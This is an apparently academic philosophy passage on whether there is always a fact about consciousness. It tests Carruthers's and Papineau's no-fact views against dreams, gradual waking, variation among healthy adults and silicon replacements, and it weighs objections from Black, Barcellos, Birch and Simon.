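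The experiments therefore count heavily against the idea that dreams are only stories we have on waking. They don't prove that an unreflective dream feels like something, because we would need a theory to connect even a perfect record of the dreaming brain with feeling. Most people will say they need no theory to know that a nightmare was frightening. That confidence makes ordinary dreamers a good example for the instability objection.

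### Carruthers's test and the ordinary dreamer

Suppose a man dreams that a dog is biting his hand. He is terrified and tries to pull away, but he has no thoughts about his own mind. In Carruthers's counterfactual, we suppose that the man has my dispositions to judge. If this means supposing that he begins to reflect, we have replaced his dream with something closer to a lucid one. Siclari and colleagues note that lucid dreams may involve additional frontal and parietal areas. The test would then change the mind it is meant to test, as it does with a monkey, and there would be no fact about whether the bite hurt.

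The change is much smaller in the man's case, though. People sometimes become lucid during a dream without ending it. This is perhaps the closest parallel in the study of minds to the house-hunter's visit to a second district, since the dream was already under way before the dreamer began to judge it. Monkeys never become reflective for a few minutes and then return to normal. Carruthers could therefore argue that we can evaluate the counterfactual for a dreaming adult, but he would have to assume that the bite felt much the same before the man became lucid.

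Some philosophers, including Ernest Sosa and Jonathan Ichikawa, hold that dream beliefs are really imaginings. Ichikawa points out that they don't respond to perception, don't lead to action, and come and go without any process of changing one's mind. If this view is right, a man who thinks in his dream "I have never felt anything like this" has only imagined judging his pain. It is much harder to say this of a lucid dreamer who signals to an experimenter, because she acts on her realisation that she is dreaming. Windt finds that ordinary dreamers reason too, though often badly, so the contrast between reflective and unreflective dreamers may be less sharp than it seems.

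The negative argument raises a separate problem about dreams. Dreams affect the dreamer's emotions, but he forgets most dreams, makes few sensible plans and lies still. Miguel Ángel Sebastián argues that dreams show that experience can occur without cognitive access, because the area of the prefrontal cortex that he considers the most plausible basis for such access is unusually inactive in ordinary REM sleep. Peter Fazekas and Georgina Nemeth reply that some kinds of access may not depend on that area, and researchers also dispute how inactive it is. But if Sebastián is even partly right, a dreamer's broadcast reaches fewer working systems than it did when he was awake. For part of every night, a healthy adult would then only partially match the mature human set of consumer systems.

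### Keeping an ability without using it

Carruthers could reply that the dreamer still has the abilities he needs, just as a sleeping pianist still has her skill even though she can't play until she wakes. The man with the dog still has his dispositions to think about his experiences as "this", and his systems for planning and memory are still connected to the rest of his brain. When he wakes, he can use these abilities again within moments, without learning anything new. Carruthers already makes this allowance for awake adults who are not reflecting, and he might extend it to someone who could reflect if he woke.

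This reading separates the dreamer from the monkey and the newborn, who have never had the ability. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because people in dreamless sleep or under a general anaesthetic have also kept the ability. If keeping it were enough for consciousness, every healthy adult would be conscious all night, and anaesthetised patients would feel severe pain during surgery.

Carruthers therefore needs a second condition from his theory, that some nonconceptual content is being broadcast. The ability to reflect would make it determinate whether the sleeper has states like "this", and the answer would depend on whether anything is being broadcast. If slow waves prevent contents from spreading through the brain of a woman in dreamless sleep, she is definitely not conscious. That is a better result than saying there is no fact about whether she is conscious, and it agrees with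 what most people think. It also allows that some people who report nothing on waking had a dream and forgot it.

We have to apply the two conditions in order, first holding fixed whether a sound was broadcast and then asking what the sleeper would have judged if she could have used her ability to reflect. In a 1937 experiment that Stucky describes, someone turned a doorknob near a person in deep sleep, who then woke and said that "someone had made a noise like a train". Suppose that on another night the sound reaches a sleeper's auditory cortex but is not broadcast, and she sleeps on. If we ask what she would have judged without holding fixed that the sound was not broadcast, we may be imagining her awake enough to hear the doorknob. She would then judge that she had an experience like "this", and we would wrongly conclude that she heard the doorknob in her sleep.

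But then broadcasting determines which of a person's states are conscious, and it is unclear why an ability the person isn't using should matter so much. Suppose that while the man is dreaming that the dog is biting his hand, a tiny stroke permanently destroys his ability to reflect on his experiences. He wasn't using that ability, so the dream continues exactly as before. On the positive argument, before the stroke there was a fact about whether the bite hurt, but afterwards there is none. A critic will say that since nothing about the pain changed, it was either definitely conscious both before and after the stroke or definitely conscious at neither time.

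Carruthers can answer that nothing in the dream changed. He thinks there is no extra property of feeling, so none disappeared, and the stroke affected only whether our concept clearly applies to the man's state. This is consistent, but it makes the fact about the first minute less substantial than it seemed. The man would have said that what mattered about that minute was what was happening to him, not an ability he had but wasn't using.

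The man's report in the morning can't settle the matter, any more than a recovered patient's memory can. If it did, whether the bite hurt could depend on whether an experimenter woke him with an alarm or by gently calling his name.

Papineau can make more use of sleep research, because dreams might separate physical candidates for consciousness that always occur together in waking people. If ordinary dreamers feel pain and fear without thinking about their own mental states, then higher-order thought is not one of the candidates. That would leave him with fewer undecided cases among babies and animals.

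The best evidence comes from lucid dreamers, who can report while they are asleep. But they have thoughts about their mental states, so they cannot show that experience occurs without such thoughts. Ordinary dreamers may lack these thoughts, but they usually report their dreams after they wake, when the thoughts have returned. A philosopher who wants to keep higher-order thought as a candidate can adopt Dennett's proposal that an ordinary dream becomes conscious only when the dreamer remembers it. This seems a lot to accept just to keep a candidate, and the patients who fight in their sleep make it harder to accept, but it is consistent with the reports.

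### Half awake

People wake gradually. *Cortical activity upon awakening from sleep reveals consistent spatio-temporal gradients* describes an early imaging study in which blood flow returned to waking levels first in the brainstem and thalamus, and minutes later in most of the cortex. In a more recent study, people pressed a button when they woke. Activity changed in the thalamus and the cingulate cortex before they moved, and in the rest of the cortex several seconds afterwards. According to *The Awakening Brain is Characterized by a Widespread and Spatiotemporally Heterogeneous Increase*, waking fully can take up to half an hour.

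This slow return is a problem for Carruthers's claim, in *The Negative Semantic Argument*, that it is "definitely, determinately" like something to be only partly awake. For a few minutes, a waking woman's broadcast may reach only some of her consumer systems. He can again reply that she has kept all her abilities and is only slow to use them. But then his claim would rest on those abilities, whereas he seems to base it on how obvious it is that drowsiness feels like something.

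Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness, when it's neither determinately true nor determinately false*, argues that consciousness has borderline cases and that they might occur as we fall asleep or wake up. He agrees that when we imagine waking slowly, we imagine a confused experience that is definitely an experience, such as not knowing where we are or not being able to tell the room from the dream. But he thinks we should expect this, because we can imagine what a state is like only if it is definitely like something. We will therefore never find a borderline case this way, even if we pass through one every night. Similarly, someone who looks at a crowd through a filter that shows only clearly bald men will not see any borderline ones.

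The two philosophers' claims about drowsiness are compatible. Carruthers may be right that a woman who faintly hears the radio as she wakes is definitely having an experience, even if a few seconds earlier she was in a state that was neither clearly an experience nor clearly not one. His examples are all states that a person can notice or remember, so they are not evidence about those earlier seconds. The sudden ignition that workspace theorists find in the laboratory would be better evidence. However, Schwitzgebel allows that sudden changes may be typical, and denies only that every change from unconscious to conscious is perfectly sharp.

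We can't identify a borderline case of consciousness by asking people who have just woken up, because someone who says "there was something, but I don't know what" may have forgotten a vivid dream, had a very simple experience, or been in a borderline state. Schwitzgebel does not claim that sleepers, or any other particular group, are borderline conscious.

If he is right about even a few seconds of waking, Carruthers's all-or-nothing premise is false of healthy adults, and Carruthers can no longer use it to rule out partial consciousness in a monkey. This would not trouble Papineau, who already doubts the premise. These few seconds would also add little support to the instability objection, because hardly anyone has a firm opinion about them, while people are far more certain about nightmares.

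## Healthy adults who differ from one another

A defender of the no-fact view could concede that there are no facts about consciousness in babies, in some patients and perhaps during a few seconds of waking, and still hold that there is a fact about every healthy adult who is wide awake. But healthy adults' minds also differ. One woman never forgets a face but can't plan a week ahead, while her brother plans well but forgets faces. If a monkey's partial match to the human workspace removes the fact about the monkey, a critic can ask why the brother's partial match to his sister's workspace doesn't remove the fact about him.

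### Black's argument about other adults

Suppose Anna knows that she is conscious, accepts that her workspace fully explains why, and wonders whether her friend Ben is conscious too. Black points out that people differ in what they can perceive, think and do, as individuals and across cultures, and that these differences presumably reflect differences in how their minds work. Ben's broadcasts may therefore serve somewhat different capacities from Anna's. Carruthers says that nothing determines how closely, or in which respects, an animal's workspace has to resemble a human's, and Black replies that the same is true of Ben's workspace and Anna's. If Carruthers's reasoning is right about animals, Anna has to conclude that there is no fact about whether Ben is conscious.

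Black's conclusion depends on the claim about resemblance. He also asks how anyone can be sure that another person is conscious, but this problem of other minds doesn't support his conclusion, because Ben could be conscious even if Anna couldn't be sure of it.

Even if that claim is true, the conclusion does not follow directly. There can be clear cases without an exact boundary, as with baldness. The lack of a correct way to weigh memory against planning matters only if different weightings lead to different answers about whether Ben is conscious. How similar he is to Anna will depend on the weighting, but he may be similar enough on all of them. Carruthers has already allowed that some minds count as conscious on any reasonable weighting.

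Carruthers still has to say what "close enough" means. If an exact match to Anna were required, Ben would fail on every weighting. Nearly everyone would call that standard absurd, but Carruthers has trouble explaining why. In his posts on The Brains Blog, he describes phenomenal concepts as in a sense private, with no public norms and no deference to anyone else's use. If Anna's concept of "this" depends only on her own experiences and dispositions, it is hard to see why it would apply to a friend who plans badly but not to a chimpanzee. Carruthers also can't say that adults differ from one another in a different way than species do, because the differences in complexity and conceptual sophistication that Carruthers (2018) finds between species also exist between adults. Black has therefore found a gap in the negative argument, but he has not shown that there is no fact about Ben.

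Differences between healthy adults are less of a problem for the positive argument, because it depends on whether Ben can reflect on his own experiences, not on how closely he resembles Anna. It doesn't matter if coffee tastes different to him, because the concept in question, as Simon explains, is the most general first-person concept of experience. According to Simon, Carruthers thinks this concept includes an ordinary notion of a perceptual state, which comes from the system we use to understand other people's minds. Adults differ in how well that system works, but someone who constantly misreads other people's moods usually still knows what seeing and hearing are, and that seems to be enough.

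### Papineau's patient and his men and women

Black's argument starts from people who think differently. Papineau instead imagines people who think and behave alike but whose brains work differently, and he extends his doubts about the silicon doppelganger to them.

One of Papineau's examples is a patient with brain damage whose pain mechanisms surgeons have replaced with a silicon device of the same structure. Papineau calls her "unequivocally a human being", yet for research purposes he groups her with the doppelganger, because she has kept the structure S but lost the physical property P. She might say that a pinprick hurts just as it did before the operation. Her report wouldn't settle whether it does, since the device does everything the old tissue did, including its part in her memories and comparisons. Existing implants do not raise this problem. A cochlear implant, for example, stimulates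 the auditory nerve, so the brain activity that might be the experience of sound remains biological.

In the other example, which involves no injury, Papineau supposes for the sake of argument that researchers find somewhat different arrangements of neurons behind pain in men and in women. Both arrangements carry out the same computations, and men and women say all the same things about pain. A woman could then take other women's reports at face value, because those women share all the relevant physical properties with her, but she couldn't do the same with men's reports, because men might be using the word "pain" for something else.

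Here Papineau is describing what a woman could not rule out, but he later argues that there is no hidden truth about the doppelganger's pain. The same reasoning seems to apply to men. If a woman's husband shuts his thumb in a car door, it would be neither true nor false that he is in pain, in her sense of "pain". He would have to say the same about her. They could still agree that they are both conscious, provided the rest of their brains are alike.

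The example fits badly with Papineau's own account of reference, on which phenomenal concepts have the function of tracking the experiences of human beings, including men. If the concept of pain tracks pain in both sexes, it can't refer to an arrangement of neurons that only women have. It has to refer to something both sexes share, such as the common computation or some broader kind of neural activity. There would then be a fact about whether the husband's thumb hurts. The case for saying that the doppelganger is in pain would also be slightly stronger, because one of the possible referents it lacks would have been ruled out. So variation among humans could reduce the number of undecided cases. To reach the opposite result, Papineau has to assume that a woman's concept might track only pains physically like hers. That assumption fits his idea that phenomenal concepts quote a person's own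 experiences, but if it is right, being human is no longer enough to ensure that there is a fact about whether someone is in pain.

Papineau accepts that we can conceive of someone to whom grass looks the way ripe tomatoes look to everyone else, although she calls grass "green" like the rest of us. He thinks this doesn't happen, because normal humans are physically alike in the relevant ways. If an engineer rewired someone so that the brain state normally involved in seeing red took over the role of the state for green, Papineau would no longer rely on her reports of how grass looks to her. His confidence in other people's reports therefore rests on an empirical claim about how physically alike we are.

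### How alike healthy adults are

A difference between two people can cast doubt on whether there are facts about their consciousness only if it affects something that might be consciousness itself, not just what they are conscious of. Carruthers relies on this distinction when he says that even a faint experience is wholly an experience.

Many differences in perception are of this harmless kind. When people adjust a mixture of red and green light until it matches an orange light, women tend to find men's matches too red or too green. Age and skin pigmentation also affect how much light of each colour reaches the receptors in the eye. Two people with normal colour vision may therefore see slightly different oranges. Both still see something, their brains broadcast what they see, and neither lacks any of the physical properties that are candidates for consciousness.

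People with aphantasia can't form visual images at will, or form only very faint ones. They see normally, and many say that they dream in pictures. They lack one kind of content, so neither view gives a reason to doubt that they are conscious. But if Papineau is right that phenomenal concepts quote experiences, a woman with aphantasia may be able to use her phenomenal concept of red only while she is looking at something red. Her experience then is still as good a case of seeing red as anyone's.

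Some people also say that they have little or no inner speech. Since inner speech is something people experience, its absence seems to be another difference in the contents of experience. The absence would matter more if people needed silent words to think of a pain as "this", because Carruthers's positive argument depends on that ability. People without inner speech are useful evidence because, unlike many patients with aphasia, they can describe their experiences in detail. If they are right, people can reflect on a pain without inner speech. But they may be wrong, since inner speech is easy to overlook.

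Memory is a harder case. A few healthy adults say they can't relive any event from their past, although they know what happened and live ordinary lives. Long-term memory is on Carruthers's list of consumer systems, and in these people part of it seems to be missing or very weak. Nobody doubts that they are conscious. Carruthers can agree, because they have everything else on the list, but he must then accept that a mind can be definitely conscious without being able to relive its past. Claude has no memory of events that lasts beyond a conversation. By the same reasoning, that gap alone could not remove the fact about whether Claude is conscious, although Claude differs from people in many other ways.

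Some people born deaf grow up without access to a sign language and reach adulthood without a full language. They may be healthy, intelligent and able to look after themselves. They raise the same questions for Carruthers as the man with severe aphasia, except that whether there is a fact about their toothaches being conscious might depend on whether anyone taught them to sign. They are also harder to dismiss as abnormal cases, since there may be nothing wrong with their brains.

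Differences that are only in the brain matter less to Carruthers. According to Barcellos, he describes the global workspace mainly in cognitive terms and doesn't identify consciousness with specific neural patterns. So if Papineau's men and women think alike, Carruthers has no reason to treat them differently. Papineau does have to consider such cases, and language provides a real example. Most people's speech depends mainly on the left hemisphere, but in some healthy people, more often left-handers, it depends mainly on the right. Hardly anyone would doubt what left-handers say about their pains because of this, but it is harder to say why Papineau shouldn't doubt it.

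### What counts as normal

Defenders of the no-fact view can reply that people who differ only slightly still have every candidate property. A slow planner still plans, and someone who describes her pains badly still describes them. A monkey, by contrast, makes no verbal reports, and the doppelganger has none of the carbon-based activity that P requires. This reply works for colour vision, imagery, inner speech and most differences in skill. It also explains how two people can differ in thousands of ways and both be definitely conscious.

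It works less well for someone who lacks a whole capacity, such as the deaf man without a language. Carruthers limits his claim to a "normal fairly mature human" but does not say whether this man is normal. He could make the limit more precise by using the evidence for his theory, global workspace theory. In *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, Birch (2020) says that on a cautious reading the theory applies only to adults who can report their experiences, because the experiments behind it rely on such reports. If "normal" means "able to report", the people with aphantasia or poor memory for events are normal, and so is the patient with the silicon device. The deaf man is normal only if his gestures count as reports. This definition is not arbitrary, but it is based on where the theory has been tested. It leaves open which of a reporting adult's systems could be absent while there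 is still a fact about consciousness, and Birch finds no principled way to settle this using the theory.

Papineau can't define "normal" in this way, because the doppelganger reports pain too. He relies on similarity in the relevant physical respects, but which respects are relevant depends on whose reports we accept. Suppose researchers study only people whose speech depends on the left hemisphere. They might include that arrangement in P, since everyone they tested would have it. When they test people whose speech depends on the right hemisphere, they could either drop the arrangement from P or stop trusting the new reports. Every researcher would drop it. But if they treated the patient with the silicon device the same way, they would have to drop carbon-based activity from P as well. Papineau refuses to do that, so he needs a reason to trust the people with right-hemisphere speech and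 not the patient. He can truthfully say that the patient is much less like other people. But someone has to decide how much difference is too much, and his argument was supposed to show that our concepts don't determine this.

Birch says the candidates occur together in humans, but adds "fully conscious" in brackets. If that means humans who have every candidate, the claim is true by definition. If it means humans who are awake and healthy, the claim is empirical, and future research could find exceptions. Papineau's men and women would be one, and nobody can rule out in advance that the two halves of humanity differ in some respect that matters.

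A narrower idea of consciousness would make these differences less important. If consciousness depends only on a core broadcasting mechanism, a possibility Birch defends in *Global workspace theory and animal consciousness*, then Anna, Ben and the deaf man can differ in everything outside the core without this affecting whether they are conscious. But many animals may share the core, so Carruthers can't use it to preserve facts about consciousness in human adults without giving up much of what he says about animals.

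### "I am conscious now"

If Anna can't find a tolerance that includes Ben, she may fall back on her own case, which seems secure. On the positive argument, supposing that she has her own dispositions changes nothing, and she already judges that she has states like "this". On the negative argument, her workspace matches itself in every respect. On Papineau's account, her thought "I am conscious now" is also true whichever candidate the word "conscious" picks out, as long as she has them all.

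Anna's thought "I am in a state like this" might be guaranteed to be true even if her brain turned out to be unusual. Suppose she learns that doctors replaced much of it with silicon when she was a child. On Papineau's view, there may then be no fact about whether she is conscious in the sense in which other people use the word. But her concept quotes her own states, so the thought is true whenever she has it. Similarly, "I am here now" is true whoever thinks it and wherever they are, so a lost walker can't use it to work out where she is. Nor can Anna work out from her certainty about her present experience which physical property she has, or whether Ben has it.

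Black accepts that each of us keeps this much, and someone could consistently accept nothing further. That position is uncomfortable, though, because the argument that excluded Ben also applies to Anna's past. This morning she had a headache and a fever, and could barely follow a conversation. If only an exact match to her present workspace is enough, there is no fact about whether that headache felt like anything. She can avoid this by allowing some differences, but Ben may differ from her present self less than she did this morning. The problem arises for someone who accepts the negative argument and allows no differences. It doesn't arise from the positive argument if she could still reflect on her headache, or from Papineau's if her brain still had every candidate.

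Anna would also find it hard to tell anyone what she believes. If she says that there is a fact only about her own consciousness, Ben will say the same about his. In a shared language, these claims contradict each other. If each is using a private concept, they may both be right, but they are not talking about the same thing. She can't settle the matter by saying that everyone is definitely conscious in their own case, because "everyone" includes Ben, and she has said that there is no fact about him.

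## Whether the denial defeats its own premises

A conclusion can be true even if it is very hard to accept. So although most people will think something is wrong with an argument that leaves Anna unable to say that Ben is conscious, their reaction doesn't refute it. It would be more damaging to show that Carruthers or Papineau relies on premises that contradict each other, or that the no-fact view removes the evidence for one of its own premises, because either would be a fault by their own standards. Critics have made five charges that seem to be of this kind, but some of them show only that the view is unwelcome.

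### Losing the evidence for workspace theory

Black argues that when Carruthers denies that there are facts about whether infants and some patients are conscious, he weakens the theory that led him to deny them. Black expects him to reply that scientists can use people's testimony to find out which humans are conscious, and then look for what they have in common. Black answers that scientists also need to know which humans are not conscious, and would have to learn this from testimony too. He concludes that a satisfactory theory might apply only to humans, but would have to apply to all of them.

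This answer doesn't distinguish unconscious people from unconscious states. Carruthers, in *2. The Global Workspace*, cites experiments in which the stimulus stays the same and people are aware of it on about half the trials, so the experimenter doesn't need an unconscious person for comparison. Similarly, a linguist can work out the grammar of English from the sentences fluent speakers accept and reject, without deciding whether a two-year-old speaks English yet.

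Dehaene relies heavily on animal studies and thinks many animals share the workspace. Black also worries that if only creatures with certain human capacities have a workspace in the relevant sense, much of the usual evidence no longer supports the theory. Carruthers considers a related worry in *Global-workspace theory*, a chapter of his 2019 book. He acknowledges that much of the evidence comes from nonhuman animals but argues that using it doesn't beg the question of whether they are conscious.

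He can defend this by using humans and monkeys as evidence for different claims. Recordings from monkeys help to show how a brain broadcasts information, and experiments on people show that broadcast information is what they report experiencing. Neither claim requires assuming that a monkey feels anything. Physiologists learned a great deal about how human nerves carry signals by studying squid, without having to decide whether squid feel pain.

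Comparing what adults report seeing with what they miss is enough to support the claim that experience and broadcasting go together in adults, but not to show which of the systems receiving the broadcast matter. When a healthy adult sees a picture, its content becomes available to memory, planning, speech and reflective thought, and when she misses the picture it becomes available to none of them in the usual way. These results fit equally well with the hypothesis that consciousness is broadcasting to the full human set of systems and the hypothesis that it is broadcasting to a smaller core that many animals share. To tell which is right, researchers would need people who lack some of the systems, but on the no-fact view many of those people can't serve as evidence, because there is no fact about what they feel.

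Carruthers also supports the human version by arguing that global broadcasting can explain why people find consciousness so puzzling. People are puzzled because broadcast contents reach the systems they use to reflect on their own experience. In a passage that Black quotes, he gives this as his main reason for identifying consciousness with broadcasting. The experiments don't show whether consciousness is broadcasting or something that accompanies it because, as he allowed in his 2017 talk, even someone who believes in qualia could accept broadcasting as an account of which human states have them.

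This evidence also comes only from adults, so the no-fact view doesn't remove it. It may be weaker than Carruthers thinks, since Barcellos cites research suggesting that the puzzlement is less widespread among people without philosophical training than philosophers assume. It also doesn't show that experience requires reflection. Explaining why people find experience puzzling may require mentioning their reflection, but the experience itself may not depend on it, just as Mercury's orbit didn't depend on the astronomers who were puzzled by it.

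Black's charge therefore shows that Carruthers has to accept a theory with a narrower range than its developers intended, and that he rules out many of the cases that might have been evidence against his version of it. It doesn't show that the view is inconsistent.

### If content comes in degrees

Barcellos claims to find a contradiction between Carruthers's theory of consciousness and his premise that consciousness is all-or-nothing. The argument is short:

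1. Consciousness is globally broadcast nonconceptual content and nothing more.
2. Representational content comes in degrees.
3. So consciousness comes in degrees.

Carruthers accepts the first step but rejects the conclusion. He holds that consciousness is this content, so whatever is true of one must be true of the other. He therefore can't say that consciousness is an all-or-nothing property that merely depends on a graded one.

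The argument therefore depends on the second step. Barcellos borrows Michael Tye's example of the word "meat", which once meant anything edible and later came to mean flesh. The change was presumably gradual, so there must have been a period when it was unclear which of the two the word represented. This example concerns concepts, whereas Carruthers's theory is about nonconceptual content, so Barcellos adds an ambiguous drawing that people can see either as a rat or as a man. He says that a viewer's perception changes gradually from one to the other, and that such changes also occur in infants and animals, which may lack the relevant concepts.

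Carruthers has a good answer to both examples. They show that what a state represents can be unclear, and he already accepts that the contents of experience vary in richness and clarity. A woman who sees the drawing as something between a rat and a man is still wholly having an experience.

Barcellos has a better example from evolution. Some ancestors of birds had limbs that were neither clearly wings nor clearly not wings. If the capacity to represent things also evolved gradually, some early creatures probably had states that neither clearly represented anything nor clearly failed to. Carruthers can't easily deny this because, as Barcellos points out, he has endorsed a theory on which biological function helps determine what a state represents. It is unclear whether such a state has any content at all, so if it were broadcast, it would be a borderline case of broadcast content and therefore,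 on Carruthers's theory, of consciousness.

Barcellos builds his argument on content, but broadcasting raises the same problem. Schwitzgebel, in *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, suggests that there might always be a fact about consciousness if a sharp line separates what is in the workspace from what is outside it. Ignition may come close to providing that line in adults, except in the instants when a signal has reached some systems and not others.

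None of this gives a healthy adult much reason to wonder whether she is only partly conscious. Her visual states clearly represent things, and if she is wide awake they spend very little time half inside the workspace. Carruthers could claim only that adults' states are nearly always clearly conscious or clearly not. But his negative argument depends on the stronger claim that no state could be partly conscious, since otherwise a monkey's workspace, which partly resembles a human's, might make the monkey partly conscious. The stronger claim contradicts his theory if either content or broadcasting allows borderline cases. So Barcellos has found an inconsistency, but it doesn't affect the positive argument, which doesn't rely on the all-or-nothing premise.

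Carruthers might repair the negative argument with a suggestion from his 2017 talk that the concept of consciousness is all-or-nothing while the property comes in degrees. This would remove the contradiction, because the theory is about the property. There would be no fact about whether the monkey is conscious because we are applying an all-or-nothing concept to a matter of degree.

Carruthers would still have to explain why we should keep the concept of consciousness as it is. People ordinarily assume that consciousness has no degrees and that there is always a fact about whether a creature has it. *Global workspace theory and animal consciousness* argues that Carruthers applies a double standard, because he treats the first assumption as safe from anything science might discover but expects us to abandon the second. In his 2022 paper, Birch recommends that materialists give up the first,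 and he regards losing that intuition as part of what their view requires. The repaired argument is consistent, but Carruthers has given no good reason to choose his revision over Birch's.

### What fixes the meaning of "this feeling"

Carruthers denies that "this feeling" refers to a natural kind, as "water" does, because he thinks people who use the phrase intend to name only the quality they are aware of. According to Barcellos, Birch replied in 2020 with a dilemma about intentions.

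Someone who thinks "this feeling" about a burn has in mind how the burn feels, not global broadcasting, and she may believe that the feeling is non-physical. If her intention determines what her concept refers to, the concept seems to refer to a felt quality of a kind that Carruthers says doesn't exist. He could say that the concept refers to nothing, but that would mean nobody has any experiences, and he doesn't believe that. If her intention doesn't determine the reference, he can't use it to argue that the concept doesn't refer to a natural kind.

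Barcellos supports the first half of the dilemma with research on what people without philosophical training think. Some psychologists argue that people naturally think of mental states as separate from physical things. Other studies suggest that when ordinary people talk about consciousness, they mainly have pleasant and unpleasant states in mind. Barcellos infers only that such people don't intend to refer to broadcast content, not that they are right about what experiences are.

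But a person can intend to refer to something and have false beliefs about it. People who thought the stars were lamps hung in the sky were still talking about the stars. Likewise, someone who thinks of a burn as "this feeling" and believes it is non-physical may still be referring to a physical state. Carruthers can say this, but it pushes him towards the second half of the dilemma, because the person now seems to intend to refer to "this, whatever it turns out to be", which is how people referred to water before they knew any chemistry. He needs an intention that is compatible with false beliefs about its object but does not extend to the object's hidden nature.

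Carruthers might avoid the dilemma by relying on dispositions to judge instead of intentions. Barcellos reports that Carruthers, in his 2019 book, says "this" covers roughly the set of contents that would evoke the same dispositions to judge as the thought in question. What "this" covers would then depend on which of a woman's states would lead her to judge that she was having this feeling again, not on her beliefs about the nature of her feelings.

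Barcellos objects that it is unclear whether Carruthers accepts this reply, because some of his texts say that intentions fix reference and his 2019 book mentions both intentions and dispositions. That is a fair complaint about the texts, but Carruthers could settle the matter by choosing dispositions. Barcellos also objects that people's dispositions may differ because of culture or even innate make-up, and that nobody could check this independently because only the person who has the states in question can access them.

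Barcellos's own example of an ice cream on a beach suggests that dispositions may vary less than intentions do. A panpsychist, who thinks all matter has some inner quality, eats one and thinks "this is a pleasurable experience". So do a dualist and a philosopher who thinks experience involves the whole body. Barcellos uses the example to show that the three may intend to refer to quite different things. But all three would presumably judge the next mouthful pleasurable too, and none would judge a mouthful of sand pleasurable.

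Dispositions may even give Carruthers a new reason to deny that "this feeling" works like "water". Most people would stop calling a liquid water if a chemist told them it was another substance that only looked the same, but they would not stop thinking "this feeling" about a burn because a neuroscientist told them something surprising about their brains. But many people are also disposed to judge that a yelping dog is feeling something like this. Carruthers has to discount that judgement and count only those that a creature would make about its own states. He would need to defend this choice, and Barcellos complains that he has not justified his theory of meaning. If that theory produces the indeterminacy, we might do better to change it.

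So if Carruthers settles on dispositions, Birch's dilemma doesn't reveal a contradiction, but Carruthers's conclusion about animals still depends on a disputable theory of meaning.

### The doppelganger that "definitely feels as it does"

The objection to Papineau is that he contradicts his own conclusion. He denies that there is a fact about whether the silicon doppelganger is in pain, or even conscious. Yet he also says that the doppelganger "definitely feels as it does, however that is", and that he doesn't want to call its experience indefinite. If it has an experience that definitely feels some way, then it is conscious, and there is a fact of the kind he denies.

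The remark is harmless where he first makes it, about pain, because a creature can definitely have an experience that isn't clearly pain. When he turns to consciousness in general, he writes instead about how it is for the doppelganger and about its "mode of being", and says that our concept doesn't settle whether this mode of being is enough like our own to count as conscious. He expects readers to object that a light is either on or off. He answers that the phrase "like something to be" can't settle the question. Cats, fish, slugs, plants and stones all have modes of being that resemble ours in some material respects and not in others, and he sees no reason to think that the phrase draws a sharp line between them.

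This answer is consistent if "it feels as it does" doesn't imply that it feels any way at all. A shop that gives everything away still charges what it charges, and in the same sense a doppelganger that feels nothing still feels as it does. The test that Mole borrowed from supervaluationism separates the two claims. If consciousness is the structure S, there is some way the doppelganger feels, and if consciousness is the physical property P, there isn't. "It feels as it does" is true in both cases, but "there is some way it feels" is true only in the first. Papineau can therefore assert the former sentence as long as he doesn't assert the latter.

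He would have to revise some of his other phrases. "How it is for the doppelganger" suggests that the doppelganger has a point of view. He also says that we form phenomenal concepts by mentally quoting an experience, so if the doppelganger forms such a concept in the same way, it must have an experience to quote. He could say instead that it quotes one of its states, and that it is unsettled whether that state is an experience. With these changes his view is consistent, so the charge shows only that he expressed it badly.

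But the changes also remove the reassurance that his remark seemed to offer. Suppose that doctors have gradually replaced all of Anna's brain with silicon parts of the same structure, and her brother asks whether she still feels anything. Papineau could tell him that she definitely feels as she does, but on the only reading open to him, the same is true of her wedding ring. Her brother will find this a terrible answer, though it is consistent.

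### Zombies and borderline cases

Simon (2016), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, gives a careful defence of the idea that the light must be either on or off. A light may be very dim, he says, but if it shines at all, it is on. His argument starts from the claim that zombies are conceivable, which Carruthers and Papineau both accept. Put simply, it runs:

1. If something is a borderline case of a word, then some description of it shows fully competent speakers why it is one.
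2. Nobody could deduce from the physical facts and the rules for using our words that not everything is definitely a zombie.
3. But if a physical description showed that a creature was a borderline case of "phenomenally conscious", someone who knew the description and the rules could deduce exactly that.
4. So no physical description shows that a creature is a borderline case.
5. No other description does so either.
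6. So "phenomenally conscious" has no borderline cases.

Simon calls the first premise the Positive Characterization Thesis. A positive characterization describes a borderline case in a way that lets someone who has mastered the word see why the case is borderline. For example, "five feet ten" does this for "tall" in a room of ordinary European men. "Borderline case of 'tall'" is also true of a man of that height, but it doesn't count because it doesn't show what makes him borderline.

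The second premise, the Deep Gap Principle, is a little stronger than the claim that zombies are conceivable, because it implies that we couldn't deduce facts about consciousness even if we knew all the rules of our language as well as all the physical facts. Simon supports it by pointing out that we seem to know perfectly well how to use "phenomenally conscious" but are still puzzled about how consciousness is connected with the brain. He thinks the deduction fails because too few rules connect the two kinds of description.

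Simon defends the fifth step by going through the other descriptions that philosophers have offered. One describes a creature that definitely feels either pain or nothing, although it is vague which. He replies that we would then need to describe a borderline pain of that kind, which is just as hard. Another describes someone who listens through headphones to quieter and quieter sounds until she can't tell whether she has heard one. But there may be an exact point at which she stops hearing them, even if she doesn't know where it is. He admits that he has no general proof that every such description fails.

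Someone who thinks that nothing is left to know about a creature's consciousness once we know the physical facts might want to deny that zombies are conceivable. Carruthers and Papineau can't, because their main reason for believing in phenomenal concepts is that these explain why zombies are conceivable. They could more easily reject the first premise. People in 1750 weren't disposed to recognise viruses as borderline cases of living things, but we are now. Simon could say that the rules for "alive" already covered viruses and that people had failed to notice. But then we may have failed to notice something about "conscious" too, a possibility he takes seriously. He allows that we might one day describe borderline cases of consciousness in terms that nobody has developed yet. His example involves Russellian monism, the view that matter has an inner nature that physics doesn't describe and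 that explains consciousness.

Papineau doesn't need to reject any of the premises, because the conclusion is only that there are no borderline cases. Simon distinguishes vagueness from other kinds of indeterminacy, and mentions Saul Kripke's discussion of whether anything determines what we mean by "plus". If nothing does, there may be no fact about whether some additions are correct, but hardly anyone would call "plus" a vague word. Papineau uses the word "vague" for his own view, but his comparison with whale oil shows that he means something closer to the indeterminacy Kripke discussed. He relies on materialism, which he defends with empirical evidence, rather than claiming to deduce his conclusion from physical facts and the rules of language alone. He can therefore accept that nobody could rule out zombies just by thinking.

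Materialists find it hard to say what could make "conscious" refer to one physical property and not to a slightly different one. Papineau's view was meant to solve this problem, which Simon says is even harder if the word isn't vague. Papineau can reply that nothing makes the word refer to exactly one of these properties.

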